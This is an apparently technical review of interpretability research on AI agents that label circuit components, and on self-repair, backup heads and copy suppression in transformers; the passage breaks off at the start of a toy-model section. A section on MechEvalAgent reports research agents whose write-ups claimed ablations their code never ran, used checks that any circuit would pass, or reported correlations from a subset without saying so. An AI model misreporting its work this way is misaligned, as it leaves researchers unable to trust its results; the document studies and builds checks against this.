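An attention head is harder to label than a feature. A feature has one activation at each token, so an explainer can read the excerpts where that number is highest. A head has no such number, and its role depends on where it attends, what it copies and which later components use the result. Researchers usually work out a head's role by guessing, testing the guess and revising it. An AI agent could take over this work if it can choose good experiments and interpret the results correctly.

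In a 2026 study, Haklay and colleagues tested this on six published circuits, using an agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent receives a list of the circuit's components and 20 example prompts, and has to explain what each component does. It doesn't search for the circuit itself.

### The agent's loop

The agent studies one component at a time. It starts with the results of running the first two tools below on that component for 10 of the prompts. In each round, it reads the latest results, states three to five hypotheses to explain them, and chooses experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses.

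It has four tools:

- **Attention patterns** show how much a head attends to each earlier token from a chosen position.
- **The logit lens** applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to a component's output, which shows the tokens that the component would promote by itself.
- **Activation patching** reports how a patch changes the probabilities of the next token.
- **Token positions** number the tokens in a prompt, so that the agent can aim an experiment at the right one.

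The instructions require at least some patching, because attention patterns and the logit lens can't show what a component causes. When the agent is satisfied, it writes a description of one to three sentences with a summary of the evidence. Claude then groups components with similar descriptions, without running more experiments.

Haklay and colleagues show one run in which the agent studied head 9.9, one of the name movers in the IOI circuit. In the first three prompts, the head gave 81% to 87% of its attention to the recipient's name. The agent's hypotheses included that the head finds recipients after verbs of giving, that it finds whichever person isn't acting, and that it attends to names near the start. To test these, the agent tried sentences with "talked to" and "listened to", reversed the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head attends to the person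 who hasn't acted and promotes that person's name after "to".

This is close to the published account, but the full answer contains mistakes. The agent claimed that the head carries information about position and structure, not about which name appears there, but in the agent's own logit-lens results the head's output strongly promoted the name it attended to. The agent also argued that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments tested. A judge could still match the answer to the right published description, so a correct match doesn't mean the whole explanation is right.

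### Six circuits and three scores

The six circuits come from earlier research, in which people had described each component and sorted the components into groups:

| Model | Task | Groups | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 6 | 18 heads |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-than | 2 | 8 heads and 4 MLP blocks |
| GPT-2 small | Acronyms, such as "CEO" | 3 | 8 heads |
| GPT-2 Medium | Colours of objects | 3 | 27 heads |
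| Pythia-160M | IOI | 7 | 14 heads |
| LLaMA-7B | Contents of labelled boxes | 4 | 64 heads |

Haklay and colleagues used 18 of the 26 heads in the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The eight heads missing from their list are the backup name movers, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent can label backups.

The agent's tools wouldn't help much with backups anyway. The patching tool reports the effect of each component separately, so it gives the agent no direct way to remove the name movers and then examine another head. The tool's instructions also list only two explanations when patching has no effect: the component has no influence on the answer, or it carries the same information on both prompts. They don't mention that another component might make up for the loss, so an agent that followed them could easily dismiss a backup head as irrelevant.

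Two of the three scores use OpenAI's GPT-5 as a judge. It receives one of the agent's explanations and picks the published description that fits it best.

- **Component functionality accuracy** is the share of components for which the judge picks the right description.
- **Cluster functionality accuracy** applies the same test to the agent's groups. For each group, it takes the share of components that belong to the published group the judge picked, then averages the shares. If three of four components are right in one group and both are right in another, the score is (75% + 100%) / 2 = 87.5%.
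- **Component assignment accuracy** compares the groups directly, without a judge. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones in the way that gives the most agreement, then counts the components that fall in matching groups. Suppose the published groups are {A, B, C} and {D, E}, and the agent's are {A, B} and {C, D, E}. Four of the five components match, so the score is 80%.

The judge's task is multiple choice, and some of the choices are easy. For the greater-than circuit, the judge chooses between only two descriptions, one for heads that find the start year and one for MLP blocks that compare numbers.

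### More experiments did not raise the scores

To test whether the agent's experiments helped, Haklay and colleagues compared it with a one-shot system. They ran all the tools on 10 of the prompts, using randomly chosen prompts for the patching. Claude then interpreted the results in a single pass and could not request more.

The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds of experiments per component but did about as well as the one-shot system. Both came fairly close to the human accounts but did not consistently match them.

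One possible reason is that the scores don't measure what the extra experiments can reveal. The agent tested its ideas on unfamiliar sentences, including some in which both people act and some about companies instead of people. These tests can show that a description is too narrow or too broad. But the agent is scored against a description that people wrote for one task, so it gets no credit for learning how a head behaves elsewhere. It may even lose points if its more general description looks less like the published one.

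### When the published label is doubtful

The scores are also based on the assumption that every published description is correct. In the Pythia-160M circuit, earlier researchers had called head 2.6 a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show it attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

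This figure is for a single head, which may be more consistent on IOI sentences than on ordinary text. Haklay and colleagues found similar problems in a larger check of the circuit for tracking the contents of boxes. The prompts for this circuit list objects in labelled boxes and then ask what one of the boxes contains. The published account assigns 40 heads the role of fetching the right object. Haklay and colleagues ran all 40 on 500 examples, and by their figures 28 attended most to the right object less than half the time. Head 15.5 did so in 90% of examples and head 14.13 in 2%. Some heads did nearly the opposite of their description. For example, head 24.5's top prediction on the logit lens was a wrong object from the prompt 66% of the time.

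A head can attend to the right object in fewer than half of the examples and still contribute to the answer, since each prompt contains several objects and many other words. But using one label for all 40 heads hides large differences between them. If the agent notices such a difference and the judge marks its explanation wrong, the better explanation gets a lower score.

### Does the agent reason or remember?

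The IOI circuit is one of the most discussed results in the field, so a language model may have learned it during training. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the circuit without running experiments or using the web. The answer printed in their paper puts 16 of the test's 18 heads in the right class, with the correct layer and head numbers. It also wrongly adds two heads to the duplicate-token class.

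GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit. It named head 10.10 as a backup name mover that takes over when the main name movers are disrupted. Adding the backup heads to the IOI test would therefore not be enough to show whether an agent can identify backups, because a model could label some of them from memory.

It is hard to tell from the agent's answers whether it relied on memory. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms, although one of the one-shot system's answers used "name mover". Both systems made mistakes even though Claude could recite most of the circuit.

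A model can also guess well without remembering the paper. When asked about the box-tracking circuit, Claude said it had no confirmed information, then outlined an algorithm much like the published one. It could have guessed this because there are few sensible ways to find what a box contains.

To separate memory from reasoning, Haklay and colleagues scrambled the experimental results on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed them with the originals:

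noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

The agent receives the true results when α is 0 and only shuffled results when α is 1. The accuracy of both systems fell substantially once α was above 0.7. It would have been the same at every α if they had relied entirely on memory, so they did use the evidence.

Below that level, accuracy barely changed, which is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to "Mary" and α is 0.7. The noisy result still includes 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for "Mary", while the shuffling puts 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 on a random token. A single result would be misleading, but over many prompts the false peaks would land on different tokens while the smaller peak stayed on the right name. Claude may have recovered the pattern this way, or it may have filled the gaps from memory. Haklay and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Renumbering the heads would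 have been a useful extra control, since the agent's instructions include the layer and number of the head it is studying.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output.

The method takes two heads, h₁ and h₂, and separately swaps their query and key weights (the KQ circuit) and their value and output weights (the OV circuit). After each swap, it compares the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares two probability distributions, P and Q, with their average, M:

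JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The distance between the heads is then

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

If swapping the KQ circuits gives a divergence of 0.04 and swapping the OV circuits gives 0.16, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. Two heads with identical weights have a distance of 0.

These distances make it possible to judge a grouping with the silhouette score. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

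s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 scores 0.67. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. Haklay and colleagues measured the distances on 40 examples per task and averaged the scores over all the heads in each circuit:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean (best) | One-shot, mean (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
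| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

The published groups beat random ones on every circuit, which suggests the score measures something real. The two systems' groups also beat random ones, but their average scores were close to 0 or below. On four of the five circuits, the best run from one of the systems scored at least as high as the published groups. Results vary so much between runs that a researcher could use the score to choose among them.

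On four circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree better with the published groups. The rank correlation was 0.74 for the IOI task in GPT-2 small and between 0.32 and 0.51 for the other three. For the IOI task in Pythia-160M, it was only 0.03.

The check covers only attention heads, and it tests how they are grouped, not whether their labels are accurate. A group of name movers would get the same score if its label were "heads that detect full stops". The published groups also score low on a scale that goes up to 1, so either their members aren't interchangeable or the swap is a rough measure of function. Heads in different layers receive different inputs, so a swap could disrupt the model even if both heads do the same kind of work.

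Backups could distort the distances in the other direction. If a swap damages a head and other heads compensate, the output hardly changes and the two heads look alike. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. In their test on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, they did not swap any of its backup heads.

### Circuits with known answers

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark from 84 small transformers that implement written programs. One calculates the share of tokens so far that are "x", and another flags words that are common in spam. Earlier researchers had compiled the programs into transformers and retrained them so that their weights looked more natural while each component kept its role, so the true role of all 163 components is known. To avoid circuits that a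 language model might have memorised, Khan and colleagues used ones that nobody had described and left out two IOI models.

The agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes one hypothesis and writes code to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times. It also gives each component one of five role tags. In the "x" model, for example, an MLP block that detects "x" is an "indicator", and the head that computes the running share is an "aggregator". Two language models score the written answers, and the lower score counts.

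| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right role tag | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Right description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

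Scores on the role tags overstate the agents' ability, because an agent that always chose "mapper" would be right for 72 of the 163 components (44%). Describing what each component does is a harder test, and the best average score on it was only 0.59.

The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they were worse at testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run, while Claude's code usually ran but its plans were weaker. In one case, an agent claimed that an MLP block detects spam by combining information from earlier tokens, then planned a test that didn't check the part about earlier tokens. The test could therefore support the hypothesis even if that part were false. The planning scores come from people's ratings of 17 components, so the differences between models are less certain than those in the other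 rows.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running the same Claude model without HyVE's fixed steps. Both systems described the whole task correctly 76.7% of the time, so they would have scored the same on an evaluation that checked only that description. But Claude Code intervened on the model it was studying in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

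The benchmark's circuits average about two components each, so Khan and colleagues also tried a circuit with ten components from Llama-3-8B, which adds three numbers. The paper that described it appeared after the reported training cutoffs of the models they used. Three people rated the agents' descriptions:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
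| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini's descriptions were the best on the small models but the worst on this circuit. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the logit lens linked the component's output to the answer. This circuit contains redundant routes and backup heads, so some components look important but have little effect when an experimenter intervenes on them. Claude and GPT-5.4 generally distinguished these components from the necessary ones. This result is encouraging for research on backups, but it comes from one circuit. Recognising that a component is redundant also doesn't show that its effect grows when another component is removed.

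### Agents whose claims don't match their code

An agent's report can describe a test that never took place. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chenhao Tan, 2025), a talk about checking the work of research agents, gives several examples. One agent claimed to have run ablation studies, but its code contained none. Another had to validate a circuit for a task like IOI, but it only checked whether each component was on the list of components it had already chosen, a check every circuit would pass.

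Tan and his co-workers built MechEvalAgent to catch such failures. It runs on Claude Code and receives a project's plan, code, data and report. Separate agents go through checklists on three questions:

- **Coherence:** does the code follow the plan, and do the results support the claims?
- **Reproducibility:** does the code run, and does another agent get the same results without reading the report?
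- **Generalisability:** do the findings hold for another model or for new data?

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested the system on 30 interpretability projects. Agents had produced 20 of them, half by replicating published research and half by exploring open questions. The other ten were repositories by human researchers. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence. Many of the failures were ordinary mistakes that human researchers also made, such as missing packages or array shape errors.

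Other failures affected the findings. In a replication of the acronym circuit, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's outputs and the model's, but a rerun gave 0.72. The agent had calculated the correlation on only some of the examples, and readers could not have discovered this from its report.

MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of checks. It found 67 of the 87 failures people had found, along with 51 they had missed. When Bai and colleagues stopped the evaluator from running code, or gave it only the report, agreement fell to about 45% on average. These restricted versions also failed too many projects.

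The 51 extra failures may include false alarms, because the evaluator ran three times on each project and one failed run was enough to fail a check. Only one person checked each project, and all three checkers had co-written the study. They rated the evaluator's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but Tan acknowledges that his team doesn't yet know how to evaluate an evaluator.

### Finding the component that fits a description

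Stronger agents have since attempted the reverse of labelling, finding a component from its description. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing. For each concept, the agent had to choose the best match from 131,072 sparse autoencoder features in one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. It could write up to 64 texts at a time and see which features they activated most, or compare the features it was already considering.

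The benchmark compares the agent's choice with a feature that experts had selected, using three scores. The first measures how prominent the feature is on texts about the concept. If r is the feature's average rank among all the features and r(expert) is the rank of the experts' feature, then

Rank = 100 × 2r(expert) / (r + r(expert))

A feature that ranks 30th on average, against 10th for the experts' feature, scores 50. Equal ranks give 100.

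The second score, Activation, measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from others, including similar ones such as English texts about Portuguese. It uses the AUROC, the probability that a text about the concept activates the feature more than a control text does:

Activation = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

The third, Steering, measures how the feature affects the output. The benchmark adds the feature's direction to the residual stream, and a language model rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the new text expresses the concept. Normal text and text produced with a random direction are also rated, and the higher of these two ratings is the baseline. The score is the gain over the baseline as a percentage of 4 points, so a rating of 2.5 against a baseline of 1 scores 37.5.

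| Choice made by | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |

The agents came close to the experts at finding features that respond to a concept. They were much worse at steering, which means finding features that make the model produce the concept. None of the ten agents in the full comparison scored above 31.5 for steering, even though the benchmark adjusted the intervention strength for the agents' features and not for the experts'. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misread their measurements, even when they had designed good comparisons.

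The test's design partly explains the gap in steering. During the search, the tool showed the agents only activations and ranks, so they had to choose a feature without seeing its effect on the output. Some of the experts' features came from public presets for steering, which gave the experts an advantage on this score. The low scores are therefore better evidence that activations are a poor guide to effects than that agents can't run causal tests. Letting the agents steer the model before they choose a feature would show how much of the gap comes from the missing information.

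## What happens when the main circuit is removed?

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. Most jobs in the IOI circuit are done by more than one head, so the team removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had overlooked any others. To their surprise, the margin fell by only 5%.

To find out what had taken over, the researchers repeated path patching, the test that had identified the name movers, on the model without them. Path patching replaces a head's output only along routes to the logits that don't pass through other attention heads, so it measures what the head itself adds to the answer. Heads that had raised the margin slightly before the removal were now the main contributors. Of the two negative name movers, one lowered the margin less than before, and the other, head 10.7, now raised it.

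Wang and colleagues called eight heads "backup name movers". These heads had an effect of more than 2% and did not already belong to another group. They call this choice arbitrary but say the exact selection made little difference to the circuit's behavior.

### What the eight heads did before the removal

In the undamaged model, the eight heads were not all idle copies of the name movers:

| Heads | Where they attended | What they copied |
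|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | mostly "Mary", like the name movers | "Mary" |
| 10.2, 11.9 | "Mary" and the first "John" about equally | both names |
| 11.2 | mostly the first "John" | "John" |
| 9.7 | the second "John" | unclear |

Wang and colleagues describe head 9.7 inconsistently, as copying the second "John" in their main text but writing against the name in an appendix. They did not study these differences closely. Even so, the table shows that the backups would have been hard to pick out in advance. Before the removal, for example, head 11.2 appeared to favour the wrong answer.

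### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues did not know whether other models or tasks would show the same compensation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for it in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they removed each attention and MLP layer in turn by replacing its output at the last token with its output from other prompts.

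They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer when later layers are held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is removed and later layers can respond. The total effect ought to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer can also deprive later layers of information they need. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, so later layers must have been partly compensating for the removal.

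McGrath and colleagues measured this compensation by adding up the changes in the later layers:

compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after removal − direct effect before)

Suppose that three layers contribute to the answer's logit as follows:

| Layer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed attention layer | 3.0 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| Later attention layer | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 |
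| Late MLP layer | −1.5 | −0.4 | +1.1 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.1 | −0.9 |

The compensation is 2.1, or 70% of the 3.0 that the removed layer had supplied. McGrath and colleagues found about the same share in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest.

The two lower layers in the table compensate in different ways. The attention layer supports the answer more than before, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. In their examples, attention layer 20 did this when they removed an earlier attention layer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. The MLP layer normally lowers the logit of the top answer, which they call erasure. After the removal, it has less to erase, so it lowers the logit less.

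The source of the compensation depended on the depth of the removed layer. When earlier layers were removed, most of the compensation came from attention. By layer 22 of 32, the MLP layers predicted the response better than attention did, and at layer 23 nearly all of the response came from MLP layers that erased less. The response was also most predictable at layer 23, where compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in the size of the loss. But on average, the compensation was smaller than the loss for every layer after the thirteenth.

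McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, so they couldn't tell which heads had compensated. They also measured only the logit of the top answer, so it's unclear whether the later attention layer replaced the information that the missing layer supplied to other components.

Erasure also complicates automated labelling. McGrath and colleagues point out that an erasing MLP responds to what the model has already computed, so its neurons may have no clear meaning in terms of the input text.

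### Single heads on ordinary text

Facts and indirect objects are narrow tests. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while models read ordinary text from The Pile, a large training dataset. They studied GPT-2, Meta's Llama-7B and the Pythia models, a family of open models in several sizes, and used a million tokens for most of them. Their measure is

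self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's results over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in every model family and size they tested. The repair was usually incomplete, so removing a head still lowered the logit a little.

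Compensation varied a lot around the averages. For the same head, later components could make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, where the model did better without the head. Head 20.14 in Pythia-410M often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect was a poor predictor of how far the logit would fall when Rushing and Nanda removed the head. Contrary to their hopes, removing single heads didn't give cleaner results than removing whole layers.

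Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attributing self-repair to a response that is present before any ablation.

### Repair without a backup: LayerNorm

Some self-repair happened where no later attention head or MLP could have compensated. In the Pythia models, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer run in parallel, so only the final normalisation step, LayerNorm, comes after a head in the last layer. Removing such a head still often did less harm than its direct effect would suggest.

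LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the length of the stream's vector. If removing a head makes the stream shorter, the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. When nothing else responds to the removal,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 1 of that, and S/S′ is 1.05. The first term is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the second is 1.05 × (−1) = −1.05. The logit falls by 0.55 instead of 1, so self-repair is 0.45, even though no other component has changed its output.

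Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream gets shorter because an output from unrelated text is less aligned with the rest of the stream than the output it replaces. When a head strongly promotes the right token, its output probably points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, because other components promote that token too. They checked head 11.2 in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 for 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation can shorten the stream so much that removing a helpful head raises the right answer's logit.

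LayerNorm explains less of what happened in the IOI circuit. Multiplying the margin of 3.56 by a ratio of 1.05 adds only 0.18. A common scale factor also can't explain why head 10.7's contribution changed from negative to positive.

Rushing and Nanda found that LayerNorm's contribution to self-repair averages about 30% of the removed head's direct effect. This is the best-known figure from this research, and they sometimes describe it as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 1 and removing it causes a drop of only 0.4, the self-repair is 0.6. A LayerNorm contribution of 0.3 is then 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair. They also capped each token's share at 0 and 100% before averaging so that extreme values wouldn't dominate, which can raise the average. Shares of −50% and 50% average 0 without the cap and 25% with it. Rushing and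 Nanda treat the 30% as a sign that LayerNorm matters, not as a precise estimate.

LayerNorm's share of self-repair is a side effect of mathematics that serves another purpose. This result changed their view of self-repair, which they had first assumed was deliberate. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed during an ablation. Holding it fixed would also help a search for backups, because any remaining self-repair must come from components that changed their output.

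### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda then looked for McGrath and colleagues' erasure in single neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to that by subtracting 0.7. Together they add 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It happens only if the neuron is responding to the head, because if some earlier component drove both, the neuron would keep subtracting.

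Removing head 10.11 in Pythia-160M led the last MLP layer, which comes right after it, to compensate on some tokens. Where the layer compensated most, the neuron that contributed most to the repair had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the removal. The layer as a whole was usually raising that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have hidden the neuron's role.

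A few neurons often did much of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda removed head 30.8 from Llama-7B, the single most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But which neurons helped depended on the text. When they removed head 10.11 from Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens, so researchers can't rely on one fixed list of a model's repair neurons.

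These figures probably exaggerate the importance of the top neurons. With thousands of neurons, the one that changes most on a given token will look important even if other neurons cancel much of its change. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out, and they see anti-erasure as one part of what the MLP layer does.

### Copy suppression

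The negative name movers also erase predictions from earlier layers, and researchers understand them better than the neurons. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, across a large sample of web text. Given "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

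McDougall and colleagues tested whether this describes the head in general by removing everything else it does, a more demanding test than most component labels have had. They let the head use only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of its output that lowered the predictions for those tokens. This reduced head reproduced 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's predictions.

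Copy suppression explains why the negative name movers help after a removal. The name movers predict "Mary", so the negative heads attend to "Mary" and push it down. Without the name movers there is less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues calculated each later head's share of the self-repair as

share = (contribution after − contribution before) / total increase across all later components

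The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the IOI "backup" because they suppressed the answer less than before.

The backup name movers raise the logit of any name they attend to, but they attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it. After the main circuit is removed, they attend more to "Mary" and copy it.

It is less clear what the later heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues tested whether it is the prediction itself, the direction in the stream that stands for "Mary". They took the change that ablation makes in the name movers' output, removed the "Mary" direction from it, and fed the rest to the later heads. Most backup heads responded almost as before, so something else in the name movers' output must control them. The negative heads also depended on more than the "Mary" direction.

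### Why would a model have backups?

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused the backup behavior. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step, so that the network can't depend too much on any of them. A model that has to work with some activations missing might well develop backup components.

McGrath and colleagues say they disproved this hypothesis, because DeepMind had trained their Chinchilla model without any dropout. The Pythia models also self-repair, and they were trained without dropout too. Self-repair can therefore develop without dropout, but dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia too, but it was weaker than in GPT-2. Dropout might explain part of that difference, but GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to produce logits, which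 Pythia doesn't. Training two otherwise identical models, one with dropout and one without, would be a better test than comparing different families.

Self-repair seems odd to an engineer, because nobody ablates a model's layers in normal use and the spare capacity looks wasted. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that "natural dropout" explains it. If training updates sometimes break a component by accident, a model that can cope with the damage will do better during training.

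Rushing and Nanda prefer an explanation in which none of the heads is a dedicated backup. Under what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer that each layer refines. Several heads can copy a name. The first one to do so also writes a signal to the stream that the name has been copied, which keeps the later heads inactive. If the first head is removed, that signal is missing, so the next head copies the name.

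They give three pieces of evidence:

- **Heads that respond to their own work.** When they added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium back into its own input, the head's direct effect fell. The more they added, the more it fell, as one would expect if the output also signalled that the job was done. Other heads did the reverse, however, and strengthened their own effect.
- **Backups that work on ordinary text.** The IOI backup heads sometimes copy names in an undamaged model, outside the IOI task.
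- **Early input for late heads.** When the backup heads received the stream as it was before the name movers acted, they began to copy names. This is the same as zeroing every component in between, so it is partly another ablation.

Rushing and Nanda also mention evidence against the hypothesis. In their experience, nothing seemed to compensate for the loss of previous-token heads or induction heads, and a circuit in which one head prepares information for another is hard to describe as a series of drafts. Their first objection may be too strong, since *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which searches for backups after a removal, reports signs of repair for induction heads and S-inhibition heads as well as for name movers.

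Once a model has learned to suppress copying, self-repair follows automatically. McDougall and colleagues discuss three possible reasons why a model would learn this. Suppression could correct overconfidence, and removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. It could undo naive copying by earlier layers, as in the "love" example. Or it could counteract a tendency to repeat the current token in models that use one matrix for both input and output, although this would not explain the suppression in Pythia.

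*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives some support to the second reason. It follows three Pythia models through a period of training in which they do worse than chance at choosing between two answers. A suppressing head is weak when performance is lowest and strong later. Giving the early models the head's final weights closed between 35% and 68% of the gap to their final performance. This is consistent with copying developing first and suppression developing later to correct it. But the experiment measured how well the models chose an answer, not self-repair.

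### How far do the findings extend?

As in GPT-2 small, later components in Chinchilla 7B and Llama-7B partly made up for a removal, and in Llama-7B this happened on ordinary text. The finding that eight heads stand in for three does not carry over as easily. In the larger models, whole layers and changing sets of neurons compensated, and neither study lists backup heads for them.

Newer models also contain a lot of erasure. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to partly counteract the one before it. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, so if two layers' outputs are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. The correction was also stronger when the earlier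 layer's output was stronger. Weakening a layer in one of these models should therefore make the next layer cancel less of it, much as the erasing MLPs did in Chinchilla.

Patrawala and colleagues did not find this layer-by-layer correction in GPT-2, so it can't be what produced the original backup heads. They didn't find it in Microsoft's Phi models either, and they suggest that the dropout in both architectures may be the reason. If so, dropout would discourage this kind of compensation, although Wang and colleagues thought it encouraged backup heads.

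*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found a more damaging kind of late erasure in Qwen2.5-3B. When the model counted the characters in a word, its last two layers lowered the probability of the correct count. The last layer's attention heads removed about 9 percentage points and its MLP another 8. This result and Patrawala and colleagues' survey of layers show that the later layers of current models contain plenty of suppression that an ablation could release, though neither measured self-repair.

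There is less evidence on when self-repair develops. Patrawala and colleagues examined copies of OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, saved during training. Layers did not consistently correct their neighbours 5% of the way through training, but the pattern had begun to appear by 21% and strengthened after that. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) measured self-repair directly, during further training on the IOI task. The repair that followed the removal of head 9.9, a name mover, grew steadily until it shifted abruptly. Further training on a task can therefore strengthen self-repair, at least for this head. Tracking the eight backup heads through GPT-2's original training would show whether they developed with the name movers or after them.

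The largest gap concerns features, the parts that researchers label most often. McGrath and colleagues listed a Hydra effect for features as an open question in 2023. Ahmad and colleagues come closest to an answer, with experiments on neurons and on directions taken from the weights of Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. Of the 81 later directions they examined, 68 responded linearly to an intervention. Those directions are smaller than heads, but they are not the learned features of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspected redundancy among transcoder features. Testing this would require removing a feature and then measuring what every other feature contributes, the same method that revealed the backup heads.

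## Why do standard searches miss backups, and how can they be found?

A backup matters most when another component is missing, so searches that test each component in an otherwise intact model often give it a score near zero. Two toy models show how this happens.

### Redundant components and dormant ones

In the first model, two components supply the answer and the output has a ceiling:

y = min(1, a + b)

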